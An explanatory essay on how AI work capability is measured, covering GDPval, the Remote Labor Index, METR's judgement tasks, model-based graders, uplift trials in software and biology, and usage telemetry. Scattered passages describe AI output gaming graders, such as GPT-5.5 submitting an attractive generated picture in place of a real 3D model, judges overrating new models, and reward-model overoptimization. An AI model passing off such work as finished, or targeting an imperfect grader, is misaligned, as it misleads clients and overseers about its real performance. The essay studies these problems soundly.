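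On average, each of these 220 tasks takes a professional nearly seven hours and would cost $361 in wages. The model gets a written request, often with reference files, and has to produce finished work such as a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. Experts from the same occupation then compare its work with a professional's without being told which is which. The researchers collected three attempts per task from each model and three grades per attempt, for 1,980 comparisons per model. The blinding was imperfect because a model's style could give it away. OpenAI's models often used dashes, Anthropic's Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

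Claude Opus 4.1 was the best model at the launch in autumn 2025, when graders rated its work as good as the professional's or better in 47.6% of comparisons. It did especially well on layout and appearance, while OpenAI's GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. OpenAI has since reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and 83% for GPT-5.4 (March 2026).

A win rate counts all losses the same, so the researchers asked other experts to review the tasks GPT-5 had lost. These experts most often rated its work acceptable but worse than the professional's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". The "catastrophic" ratings, roughly 3% of the total, covered failures such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. In 23% of the ratings, the new expert preferred the model's work.

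That last figure reflects ordinary disagreement between experts. The researchers scored each verdict as 1 for the model, 0 for the human and 0.5 for a tie, and defined the agreement between two graders as one minus the difference between their scores. Agreement averaged 71%, compared with 50% for random verdicts without ties. As a simple model, suppose one piece of work is really better and each grader independently spots it with probability *q*. Two graders then agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², which equals 0.71 when *q* is about 0.82. A majority of three such graders would be right about 92% of the time.

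Errors of this kind pull every win rate towards 50%. If single graders were right 82% of the time, a model whose work is better in 20% of cases would seem to win 31%. The distortion is probably smaller for weak models, since graders agreed more often about those. Some disagreement is not error, because one accountant may have good reasons to care most about a clear layout and another may have good reasons to care most about a footnote.

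Slow judgement also limits how much time a model saves. Patwardhan and colleagues considered a professional who tries the model once, reviews the result, and does the job alone if the result isn't good enough. If the model takes time *M*, the review takes *R*, the job takes a person *H*, and the model wins with probability *w*, the expected time is

*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) · *H*

GPT-5 worked about 90 times as fast as the professionals and won outright 39% of the time. A professional who needs 404 minutes to do the job alone and 109 to review the model's work would need about 360 minutes on average with GPT-5, a speed-up of only 1.12. Using the older GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the time, would have been slower than working without it. The calculation understates the models' benefit in one respect, because it counts every loss as a job to redo from scratch, even when the model's work was acceptable.

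GDPval's tasks are easier than many real jobs because each request contains all the necessary context. Nobody has to phone the client, use in-house software or work out what the client wants. OpenAI's researchers tested how much this matters by cutting the requests to 42% of their length on average, leaving out details such as where to find a figure or how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse and had particular trouble working out the missing context. Models also did best on tasks that take people under two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer.

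### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index (RLI), a second benchmark from the same autumn, produced very different results. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built it from real freelance projects, including product design, architecture, animation, audio, data analysis and web applications. Scale AI puts the median project at around 11.5 hours of professional work and $200. Together the projects were worth more than $140,000, according to United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype*. *AlphaEval* (2026), a later benchmark, draws on company work instead of freelance jobs.

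Each RLI project comes with the client's brief, the input files and the work that a paid professional delivered. Human evaluators stand in for the client and decide whether they would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. At launch, the best agent, Manus, reached 2.5%, which Scale Labs describes as near the floor.

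The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026 the best rate had risen to 15.8%, from a previous record of 4.2%. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved this, ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 6.3%.

Some of the increase may come from a better test setup. The newer models had a full desktop with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent acted as a demanding client and sent work back for revision, which the Center found improved the results. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, three times that of the other two new models, because it costs more to run. Comparing the three new models with each other is fairer than comparing them with the launch scores, and even in that comparison Fable 5 did nearly twice as well as Opus 4.8.

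The individual projects show the quality of the work better than the percentages do. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier models, but on close inspection the prongs holding the stone were crude. Another project required a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model it supposedly showed was a misshapen, untextured block. The Center displayed three of Fable 5's deliverables and judged that a client would not accept any of them as finished work.

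Models match professionals in most GDPval comparisons but fail most RLI projects, partly because the task descriptions differ. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* suggests that AI may do well on GDPval partly because its task descriptions are detailed, whereas RLI's clients wrote the looser descriptions that freelancers normally get. OpenAI's experiment with shortened requests supports this. The type of work matters too. RLI has a lot of animation, audio and 3D design, for which the model must operate specialised software and notice how the result looks or sounds, while a good deal of GDPval consists of documents and spreadsheets. The two scores therefore estimate performance on different populations of jobs, neither of which covers all remote work.

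GDPval's win rates fall on longer tasks, but RLI's success rate stays flat or rises slightly with the time a professional needed. Models may be unable to transcribe music that a musician could transcribe quickly, yet they can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. The Center concluded that a time horizon, which assumes longer tasks are harder, does not suit RLI's mix of projects.

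### METR's tests of research judgement

METR's updated suite for measuring AI research, published in November 2026, adds some tasks that depend on expert judgement. A program could score most of the original tasks. Kinniment and colleagues end the title of their account of the update with the observation that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

In one of these, a model designs a new AI evaluation and METR's researchers score the design. They are well suited to grade this task because they design evaluations for a living and would be the ones to use a good one. According to a Newsroom America article, METR employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, though METR rates designs from recent models, including Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar" and those from a year earlier as "clearly below the bar".

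These two statements give quite different impressions. The phrases about the bar are METR's own ratings, while "useful" reached Newsroom America through another outlet's summary. The ratings are more informative because they have several levels and show movement between them. A design can be borderline acceptable and still not be one a busy researcher would adopt. On this evidence, models have improved markedly at designing evaluations in a year and are now near the minimum standard. A reader would not expect that from "not one was useful."

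In another task, models score philosophical arguments, which tests whether they can replace an expert judge. They fell short of human performance. The task probably comes from Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a dataset of rated conceptual arguments. METR (2026) had already used that dataset for one of five tasks when it tested Opus 5.5 over ten business days before release. Anthropic could review and edit the published summary, which METR then approved.

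It also shows how expert judgement can become training data. People need time to rate an argument, but once they have, a program can instantly compare a model's rating with theirs. A developer could commission a few thousand such ratings and use them as an answer key, training on them as it would on arithmetic problems.

Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended work.

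### When models do the grading

A developer could pay for a limited number of expert judgements and train a model to imitate them, whereas the case for expert grading assumes that it has to pay an expert for every score. OpenAI did this for GDPval. Its automated grader, based on GPT-5, agrees with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agree with each other 71% of the time. In the simple model above, where an expert spots the better work 82% of the time, this grader would spot it about 75% of the time.

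An automatic grader's rate of agreement with experts does not show whether its errors are random or all point the same way. This matters because only random errors largely cancel out over many tasks. GDPval's grader did worse at grading OpenAI's own stronger models, which fits other evidence that models favour their own output. OpenAI does not consider the grader a full substitute for experts, but has put it online along with the 220 published tasks, so a developer can get the requests, the files and an automatic score without hiring anyone.

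Even a little effort aimed at GDPval can raise a model's score. OpenAI's researchers wrote general instructions telling GPT-5 to convert its documents to images, check them for formatting errors and fix any it found, and they used a GPT-5 judge to choose the best of four attempts. Stray black squares had appeared in more than half of its PDFs, and these changes eliminated them. GPT-5 inspected its work visually in 97% of runs, up from 15%. The instructions raised its win rate with human graders by five percentage points. An employer would also want the black squares gone, so the improvement was real, but it did not make GPT-5 better at accounting or law.

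The Center for AI Safety built a more elaborate judge for RLI, an agent that opens both deliverables in real applications and inspects them as a client would. The researchers set its threshold so that it accepted about as many projects from four earlier models as people had. Then they tried it on two newer ones:

| Models | Accepted by people | Accepted by the model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models, combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
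| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge put the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but greatly overstated how good the new ones were. Even if it accepted every GPT-5.5 project that people accepted, people rejected about 65% of the projects it passed. A developer that used this judge as a reward would reinforce nearly two bad projects for every good one. Some of the bad ones would probably resemble the bathroom picture, since the judge can catch that trick only by opening the 3D file and examining the shapes. Operating the software needed for this is one of the things today's agents do worst, so the judge tends to miss the same faults as the models it grades.

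A rubric makes the judge's job easier. The model only has to check whether every record has arrived, rather than decide whether the clinic's system is good. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) tried this on research planning in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*. They used a model to extract research goals, and a rubric for each, from published papers. Then they trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fairly small open model, to write research plans. An unchanged copy of the same model graded each plan against the rubric, with no human scoring during training.

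Afterwards, machine-learning experts spent 225 hours assessing the plans and the rubrics. They preferred the trained model's plan to the original model's for 70% of the research goals, compared with about 50% expected if training had made no difference, and they approved 84% of the rubric items. Human grading therefore confirmed at least the direction of the gains. For medical papers and recent preprints, the researchers used a panel of leading models as graders and measured relative improvements of 12% to 22%. These percentages are on a different scale from the experts' preferences, so they don't show how much of the measured gain people would confirm. The experts also judged plans that nobody had carried out, and a plan that reads well can still fail in the laboratory.

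A small model got better at planning research by grading its own work against a checklist. Planning research is close to a textbook case of work that takes an expert to judge, so this result is strong evidence against the idea that developers can't use reinforcement learning to train models on such work.

Further training against an imperfect grader can undo such gains. In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained a model to predict which of two summaries people would prefer, and then trained other models to score well with it. Moderate training produced summaries that people liked better. With much stronger training, people liked the summaries less and less, although the predicted preference kept rising. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, in which a large model played the part of the human judges, found that the judges' score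 follows a curve of the form

*R*(*d*) = *d* · (*α* − *β* · log *d*)

where *d* measures how far the training has moved the model from its starting point (it is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two). The constants *α* and *β* depend on the grader. The score rises at first, peaks where log *d* = *α*/*β* − 1, and then falls. A developer that only looks at its own grader will not see the peak, because that grader's score is still going up.

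A tester who uses human experts for the published score can detect this if the experts look closely enough to notice a faked render. The experts don't have to grade everything. The tester could run a model judge on all the projects, have experts regrade a random sample, and subtract the average difference between the judge's and the experts' grades from the judge's overall rate. If the judge accepted 18% of all projects, and its acceptance rate on the sample was 12 percentage points higher than the experts', the corrected rate would be 6%. The RLI results show that the tester would have to repeat the regrading for every new model. The judge was accurate for the four earlier models, so a correction based on them would have left GPT-5.5 with nearly three times its correct score.

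## Measuring what people achieve with AI

Expert graders judge the work a model produces by itself. The clinic's manager, who has already hired a freelancer, may care more about whether the freelancer will finish sooner or do a better job with an AI system than without one. An uplift trial measures this difference. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* that most evaluations compare AI systems with each other and often fail to measure how the systems affect their users.

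Supporters also think these trials are hard to game. The trials measure what a person achieved, such as a fix that a software project accepted or an experiment that worked, and no developer can put that into a model's training data. To train a model to score well, a developer would have to make people more productive, at least at the kind of work in the trial, and its customers want that anyway.

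Trials also count the time people spend writing instructions, waiting for the model, checking its work and fixing its mistakes, which most benchmarks leave out. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code from recent AI agents that had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark counts all of that code as a success, but in a trial the participant would have to spend time fixing the code that maintainers would reject.

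### Random assignment

A tester can't measure AI's effect by having the same freelancer do the clinic's job twice, once with AI and once without, because the freelancer would already know the job the second time. Comparing freelancers who use AI with those who don't is no better, because those who choose AI may be faster even without it. Randomly assigning freelancers to work with or without AI solves this problem by making the two groups alike on average in everything except the AI.

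Testers can assign either people or tasks to work with or without AI. The first trials of coding assistants assigned people. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) reports a 2022 trial that hired 95 freelance programmers, gave a randomly chosen group of them GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, and set everyone the same task. Those with Copilot took about 56% less time. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that gave 96 Google engineers a more complex task and estimated that AI saved about 21% of the time, with a wide margin of error.

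If the tester instead assigns tasks to be done with or without AI, every participant does some of each. Both sides of the comparison then include the same fast and slow workers, so a small trial can still be useful. If a tester divided 16 programmers into two groups of eight, the result would depend heavily on which group got the faster people. But one task can affect the next. A programmer who learns her way around a file with AI in the morning will work faster in it without AI in the afternoon, which makes the AI look less useful than it was. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which contains 33 guidelines, recommends choosing the unit of assignment based on how participants and tasks can affect each other. If a team shares code and techniques, the tester may have to assign whole teams.

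The comparison group matters just as much. Researchers can measure a system's total effect by comparing its users with people who have no AI, or its improvement over last year's model by comparing them with people who use that model. Security researchers usually let the comparison group use the internet, because a criminal could use it too. But search engines now include AI. METR still allowed them in the no-AI condition of its first trial, whereas the organisers of a large biology trial blocked AI tools on every device and on the network. Both choices are defensible, but the two trials measured uplift over different baselines.

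When the outcome is time, the usual estimate is the percentage change

*S* = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time with AI disallowed) − 1

so −50% means half the time and +100% means twice the time. Tasks differ so much in length that one ten-hour job could distort a simple comparison of averages. METR therefore asks participants to forecast, before the random draw, how long each task would take them. It then fits an equation of roughly this form:

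log *T* = *a* + *b* · *A* + *c* · log *F* + error

*T* is the time the task took, *F* is the forecast without AI, and *A* is 1 if the draw allowed AI and 0 otherwise. The percentage change is *S* = e^*b* − 1, so a *b* of 0.174 means tasks took 19% longer with AI. Poor forecasts make the estimate less precise but do not bias it, because participants make their forecasts before they know whether they will have AI.

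### Slower with AI, and unaware of it

METR found a *b* of about that size in its first trial. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked for an average of five years on large, well-known open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 repairs and improvements they wanted to make anyway, and a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI for each one. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour.

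Tasks took the programmers 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from +2% to +39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts surveyed by METR had predicted savings of 39% and 38%, respectively.

The evidence that AI slowed these programmers down is only moderate. The interval implies a p-value of about 0.03, and *Principles and Guidelines* would require 0.005 before accepting a new causal claim. The evidence that AI did not save them 20% of their time is much stronger, since that figure is far outside the interval. So people who had just spent weeks working with and without AI were badly wrong about its effect on their own work, which is a serious problem for using surveys instead of trials. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers in 2026, the median respondent reported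 that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2, but METR cautioned that there were reasons to doubt an effect that large.

Becker and colleagues examined 143 hours of screen recordings, tested 21 possible explanations for the slowdown, and found evidence for five. Several of those five are specific to the setting, and the researchers warned against concluding that AI was of no use to programmers in general. The projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict standards, and the participants already knew the code very well. A freelancer starting on the clinic's unfamiliar system might have gained more.

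Participants did real work, which other programmers on the projects usually reviewed. But METR asked them for tasks of at most two hours and told them to split up anything longer. The trial therefore measured pieces of consequential tasks. It could not show whether AI helps someone plan a week's work or fit the pieces together.

### The programmers who would not go without

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with better tools and more people. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported on 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories.

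| Trial and participants | Change in time with AI allowed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 programmers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, and METR considers the figures unreliable, so the table does not establish a change from slowdown to speed-up within a year.

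By then many programmers were used to agents that write and test code by themselves, and more of them refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably led more of them to refuse, though METR thinks their growing expectations of AI mattered more. The programmers missing from the trial are likely those who get the most out of AI.

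Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One held back tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty hours. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

This selection effect can be large. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI would cut the time by 60% on three of them and by 5% on the other seven, for an average saving of 21.5%. If she keeps the first three out of the trial, the measured saving will be only 5%. Random assignment does not correct this, because it balances only the tasks she submits.

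Some participants also failed to finish tasks that they had been randomly assigned to do without AI, and one completed none of his. If people give up on the hardest of these tasks, the remaining ones make working without AI look faster than it is. Parallel agents caused another problem, because a programmer can start an agent on one task and work on a second while it runs. If both tasks take up the same hour and she records an hour for each, the trial counts two hours of work instead of one.

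All of this suggests that the true savings were larger than the table shows, and METR describes its estimate as a likely lower bound. That is probably right, but some participants said that the quality of their code, or the amount of testing and documentation, differed between the two conditions. If the work done with AI was worse, whoever maintains it will have to spend part of the time saved fixing it. METR thinks it likely that AI sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but regards its data as very weak evidence of how much more.

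METR published the data, so others could look for signs of the missing tasks. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) estimated a saving of 6% over the whole sample, with 12% on tasks where the programmer had expected AI to save at least an hour and 5% on the rest. One would expect this pattern if people had held back the tasks on which AI helps most. TFD estimated a saving of about 20% after assuming that half of all tasks and programmers were missing and choosing values that favoured a large effect. TFD acknowledges that no analysis of the submitted tasks can correct for the ones that nobody submitted.

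AI also changes which tasks people take on, which would complicate measurement even if everyone cooperated. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (May 2026) distinguishes uplift on old tasks, uplift on new tasks and uplift in value. Suppose the clinic's freelancer uses AI to add text-message reminders in an hour, when doing it by hand would have taken her three days. Her uplift on that new task is very large, but she would never have offered the reminders without AI, and the clinic might have paid only $50 extra for them. Her uplift on the old task of transferring records may be modest, and her uplift in value could lie anywhere between the two.

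### One task and two models

After the second trial, METR listed several other designs. It could run shorter trials and pay more, assign AI by person, or give everyone the same task. In its November 2026 pilot, METR combined the last two and dropped the group without AI. The pilot compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.6 on speeding up a single fine-tuning script.

All participants could use AI, so people who like using it had less reason to refuse to take part. METR chose the only task, so participants could not hold any back. METR also counted only hours of active human work, not time spent waiting for an agent. By that count, people with Fable 5 needed 4.4 hours to match what the other group did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times, or 45% less time. METR published the pilot as a research note, a format it uses for unpolished work with less review.

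The 1.8 is the speedup from one model to the other, and the total uplift from AI could be much larger. If people with Opus 4.6 would do this task twice as fast as people with no AI, those with Fable 5 would do it about 3.6 times as fast. Testers could compare successive generations of models this way without needing another group that works without AI. Each comparison would add error, and the ratio might be quite different for another kind of work.

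A ratio of times can also exaggerate a small difference in results, because most of the easy improvements to a script come early. Suppose the Opus group had cut the running time by 30% after 4.4 hours and by 32% after eight. A model whose users reached 32% after 4.4 hours would be 1.8 times as fast, although its users would be only two percentage points ahead at that point. Readers need to see how both groups progressed over the whole eight hours to judge whether 1.8 is impressive.

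A fixed task also makes targeting easier. METR's own researchers had criticised the Copilot experiment for this in 2025. Its task was to write a very basic web server, which is unlike most programming and probably similar to a lot of training data. Speeding up a fine-tuning script is a better choice, since AI companies pay people to do such work. But a program can verify the result by timing the script, so a developer could easily train a model on similar tasks. People and agents also compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible in a public contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, and its past solutions are available to anyone.

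If one model had practised more on such scripts than the other, its users would do better and the trial would show a gain. That gain would be real for this task but might not carry over to other research. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because it balances the participants and not the models' training. Nothing suggests that Anthropic trained Fable 5 for such a trial, and practice that both of its models had received would partly cancel out. But once companies advertise their uplift figures, they will have a reason to train their models for the task.

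METR's earlier trials had the opposite strengths and weaknesses. An AI developer could hardly have trained for hundreds of tasks from the to-do lists of programmers on dozens of projects, but those programmers could keep their favourite tasks out of the trial. Having the tester choose the task prevents this but gives the developer a specific task to train for. Using several secret tasks, with new ones in every round, would reduce that risk. It would also make the trial more informative, because a trial with one task shows only how people do on that task, however many participants it has.

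*We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a LessWrong post, proposes another way to manage without a no-AI group. Experts would estimate how long each of about 50 tasks would take an unaided person, and engineers would then do the tasks with the latest model. One suggested task is writing a basic JavaScript interpreter, which the post estimates would take 80 hours unaided. If the engineers averaged an hour per task, testing each new model would cost roughly $10,000. The times with AI would be soundly measured, but the unaided times would be guesses, and METR's first trial showed how wrong experienced programmers can be about the difference AI makes. If the experts' estimates are a third too high, every uplift figure based on them will be too. The trend from one model to the next would be more trustworthy, because the same error affects every round. But programmers have published many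 JavaScript interpreters, so the interpreter task has the same weakness as the web server.

### Novices in the laboratory

In biology, the question is usually whether AI could help an untrained person do dangerous work. By early 2025, benchmarks were no longer much help in answering it. Luca Righetti, who helped run the largest of the laboratory trials, recalls in a note for METR (2026) that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. But a novice in a laboratory also needs manual skill and the judgement to notice when something is going wrong.

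*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a small study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. The researchers recruited ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory and gave them a harmless three-day procedure to carry out. Five had the internet and ChatGPT with OpenAI's o1 model, and the other five had only the internet. Three of the five with AI succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three.

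If AI made no difference, chance would produce a first-attempt gap at least this large in its favour about 26% of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which tends to narrow the gap between the groups. Romero-Severson and colleagues accept that they cannot determine the size of the effect from the pilot, and argue that such studies should concentrate on how AI helps or fails to help. For example, a success rate alone would not have revealed two problems they encountered. While they were preparing the study, a version of ChatGPT that could see and talk kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. The researchers switched to text and a reasoning model, which seemed to fix this, but some participants then complained that its long answers slowed them down.

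The research group Active Site ran a far bigger trial in the summer of 2025, which its article *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls the largest and longest of its kind. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked on five tasks for eight weeks, four hours a day. All of them could use the internet. A randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from. The researchers had registered completion of the three core tasks as their main outcome in advance.

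Four of the 77 people with AI managed this (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes in either group, the trial could have missed a substantial effect. The people with AI got further on average. For almost every intermediate step, more people reached it with AI than without, and those with AI succeeded at one of the core tasks about six days sooner. Using a statistical model that combined all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome. Still, it makes a very large effect unlikely for novices using that summer's models.

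Before the results came out, specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group would complete the core tasks. The trial was informative because its result contradicted these predictions. Righetti reports that several of these experts lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat. The trial also showed how rarely novices succeed without AI, which had been disputed.

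Part of the explanation may be that participants did not use the models as well as they could have. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded a picture for it to examine. But people who used the models more did no better on the one task where the researchers could check this. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show good technique. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped them.

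Novices do much better with AI when the work is done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI outperformed those with only the internet, and even outperformed experts. The two results are compatible, and together they suggest that novices in mid-2025 struggled less with finding out what to do than with doing it. A trial that stops at written plans may therefore greatly overstate what people could achieve in a laboratory. Neither kind of trial shows how much AI would help a trained biologist, who already has the practical skills and can recognise a bad answer.

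### How trials go out of date

Uplift trials depend on a comparison group, and groups without AI are getting harder to find. In software, people refuse to join them. In the Active Site trial, four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted occasionally using AI to help with the study. Leaving them out did not change the conclusions, but the trial's participants worked in a supervised laboratory on borrowed computers, an advantage few other researchers will have. Office workers in a no-AI group could use AI on their own phones.

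An employer introducing a new system can avoid some of this by giving it to randomly chosen departments first and the rest a few months later. Paskov and colleagues list such phased introductions among the remedies that experienced trial organisers suggest. Nobody has to give up a tool they already have, but the comparison group will keep using its existing AI, so the trial measures what the new system adds to the old ones. For many decisions that is the more useful figure, because the speed of programmers without AI matters little once almost all of them use it.

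Models also change while a trial is running. Righetti counted four launches of leading models during the Active Site trial, and participants received new models from the three companies as they came out. They got GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week, so the figure for "AI" averages several systems that people had for different lengths of time. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends using fixed versions, which makes clear what the trial tested. But participants may then be using a model that most people have already abandoned.

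The report on the trial came out in February 2026, six months after the last session. Four people had worked on it for more than a year, while a company typically has a few days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Righetti therefore does not expect a trial for every model. He proposes running one about every six months and using the results to check the benchmarks companies rely on in between. He notes that this makes sense only if a company can tighten its safeguards after a worrying result. That is possible for a model on the company's own servers, but the company cannot recall a model whose weights people have downloaded.

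He also suggests a continuous trial, which would keep recruiting new participants and give them each new model as it appears. This would shorten the wait for results, though the organisers would have to keep finding people willing to join the group without AI.

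## Measuring AI in everyday use

People already use AI systems at work, and the companies that run those systems keep records of that use, called telemetry. Collecting telemetry doesn't require the volunteers, comparison group or months of preparation that an uplift trial needs. If the clinic's freelancer uses a coding agent for a week, the agent's developer may have a log of every request she made, every file the agent changed and every time she told it to start again.

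Supporters of telemetry like it because nobody designed the tasks. Developers cannot prepare for specific requests in advance, and the requests include the messy files, in-house software and vague instructions that GDPval left out. Telemetry also covers a great many tasks. For a January 2026 study of how people use Claude, Anthropic analysed a million chat conversations and a million transcripts from its API, through which other companies' software uses Claude, The Decoder reports. METR describes data from wide use as very large, fairly cheap to collect and drawn from a broad range of tasks, but warns that it usually suffers from selection effects and is hard to reason about.

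As with uplift trials, supporters expect little harm if developers target these measurements, since a developer would have to get better at work its customers want done.

### From a log to a statistic

Analysts start by drawing a sample of conversations, and a sample from one unusual week could easily mislead. Earlier editions of the Anthropic Economic Index, the company's regular study of Claude use, each covered seven days. For the latest edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations every day. Requests about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends.

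The analysts also have to protect privacy, since the clinic's transcripts might contain patients' names. Anthropic has Claude analyse anonymised transcripts and gives outside researchers only aggregate data. OpenAI's September 2026 report on its own researchers left out any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users from its graph of success rates. A minimum like this makes it harder to identify anyone and removes the noisiest figures. But strict privacy rules make it harder for a person to read the conversations behind a puzzling result.

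A model then answers the same questions about every conversation. Anthropic asks about the complexity of the task, the skills involved, its purpose (work, education or personal use), how much Claude decided for itself, and whether Claude succeeded. Difficulty is usually measured by how long a person would have needed without AI. The model has to estimate this time because nobody did the task that way.

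Success is the hardest of these to judge. Sometimes the log contains good evidence, such as a passing test or a colleague's decision to merge the code into the project. Otherwise the model has to infer success from how the user behaved. A user who says thank you and starts another job is probably satisfied, unlike one who asks for the same thing three times. But a user who stops replying may have either got what they wanted or given up. Some failures also take time to discover, and the clinic might not notice for a month that some records are missing.

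OpenAI dealt with this by counting only tasks whose outcome its classifier could determine. That avoids guessing, but the excluded tasks may differ from the rest. If 30 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 30 clearly fail and 40 are uncertain, the reported success rate is 50%, while the true rate could be from 30% to 70%.

### OpenAI's reports on its own researchers

Much of OpenAI's September report is about how heavily its researchers use agents. By mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices, and the research organisation's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. For October, The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives a median of $2,400 a day and an average of 5.7 agent workdays per researcher. Researchers are relying on agents more and more, but these figures don't measure the quality of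 the agents' work. OpenAI similarly says that counts of code and experiments are easy to collect but hard to interpret. Experiments per active researcher reached a record in August, for instance, but the company also had far more computing power than in 2025.

According to the September report, researchers were posting fewer requests for technical help in one of OpenAI's main internal channels for it, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel where those requests had gone. One team had stopped holding office hours for researchers with broken experiments. Probably no one was trying to bring about these changes, so they are better evidence of usefulness than a count of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process.

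OpenAI also estimated how often agents succeeded at what researchers asked of them. Between January and July, success rates generally rose at several levels of difficulty. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. The November report gives success rates for tasks that agents completed without anyone stepping in:

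| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The averages don't show how much results vary by kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex inference coding (writing the software that runs a trained model). In interviews, OpenAI's researchers also complained about the agents' research judgement and "AI slop".

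OpenAI warned that the mix of tasks had changed between March and October. Its researchers may have got better at choosing which tasks to give the models, so the higher success rates could reflect better models, better delegation or both.

### The Anthropic Economic Index

The June 2026 edition of the Economic Index is mostly about what people produce with Claude and how much they let it decide. Writing a blog post in the chat product typically takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session that produces one in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, contains a single human prompt. The index's estimates of success and time saved come from the January edition, for which Anthropic (2026) had Claude assess transcripts from November 2025.

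According to a summary of that edition, *Anthropic Economic Index* (2026), Claude sped up tasks that require a college education 12-fold and succeeded at 66% of them. The speed-up was only nine-fold for tasks at high-school level. If a college-level job takes a person an hour, the same job would take five minutes with Claude. But if the person redoes the job alone whenever Claude fails, as in the GDPval calculation, the average time is

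5 + 0.34 × 60 ≈ 25 minutes

which is a speed-up of about 2.4, even before counting the time needed to notice the failure. Anthropic made a similar correction to its estimate of how much AI could add to annual productivity growth in the United States. Once it allowed for failures, the estimate fell from 1.8 percentage points to 1.2 using the chat data, or 1.0 using the API data.

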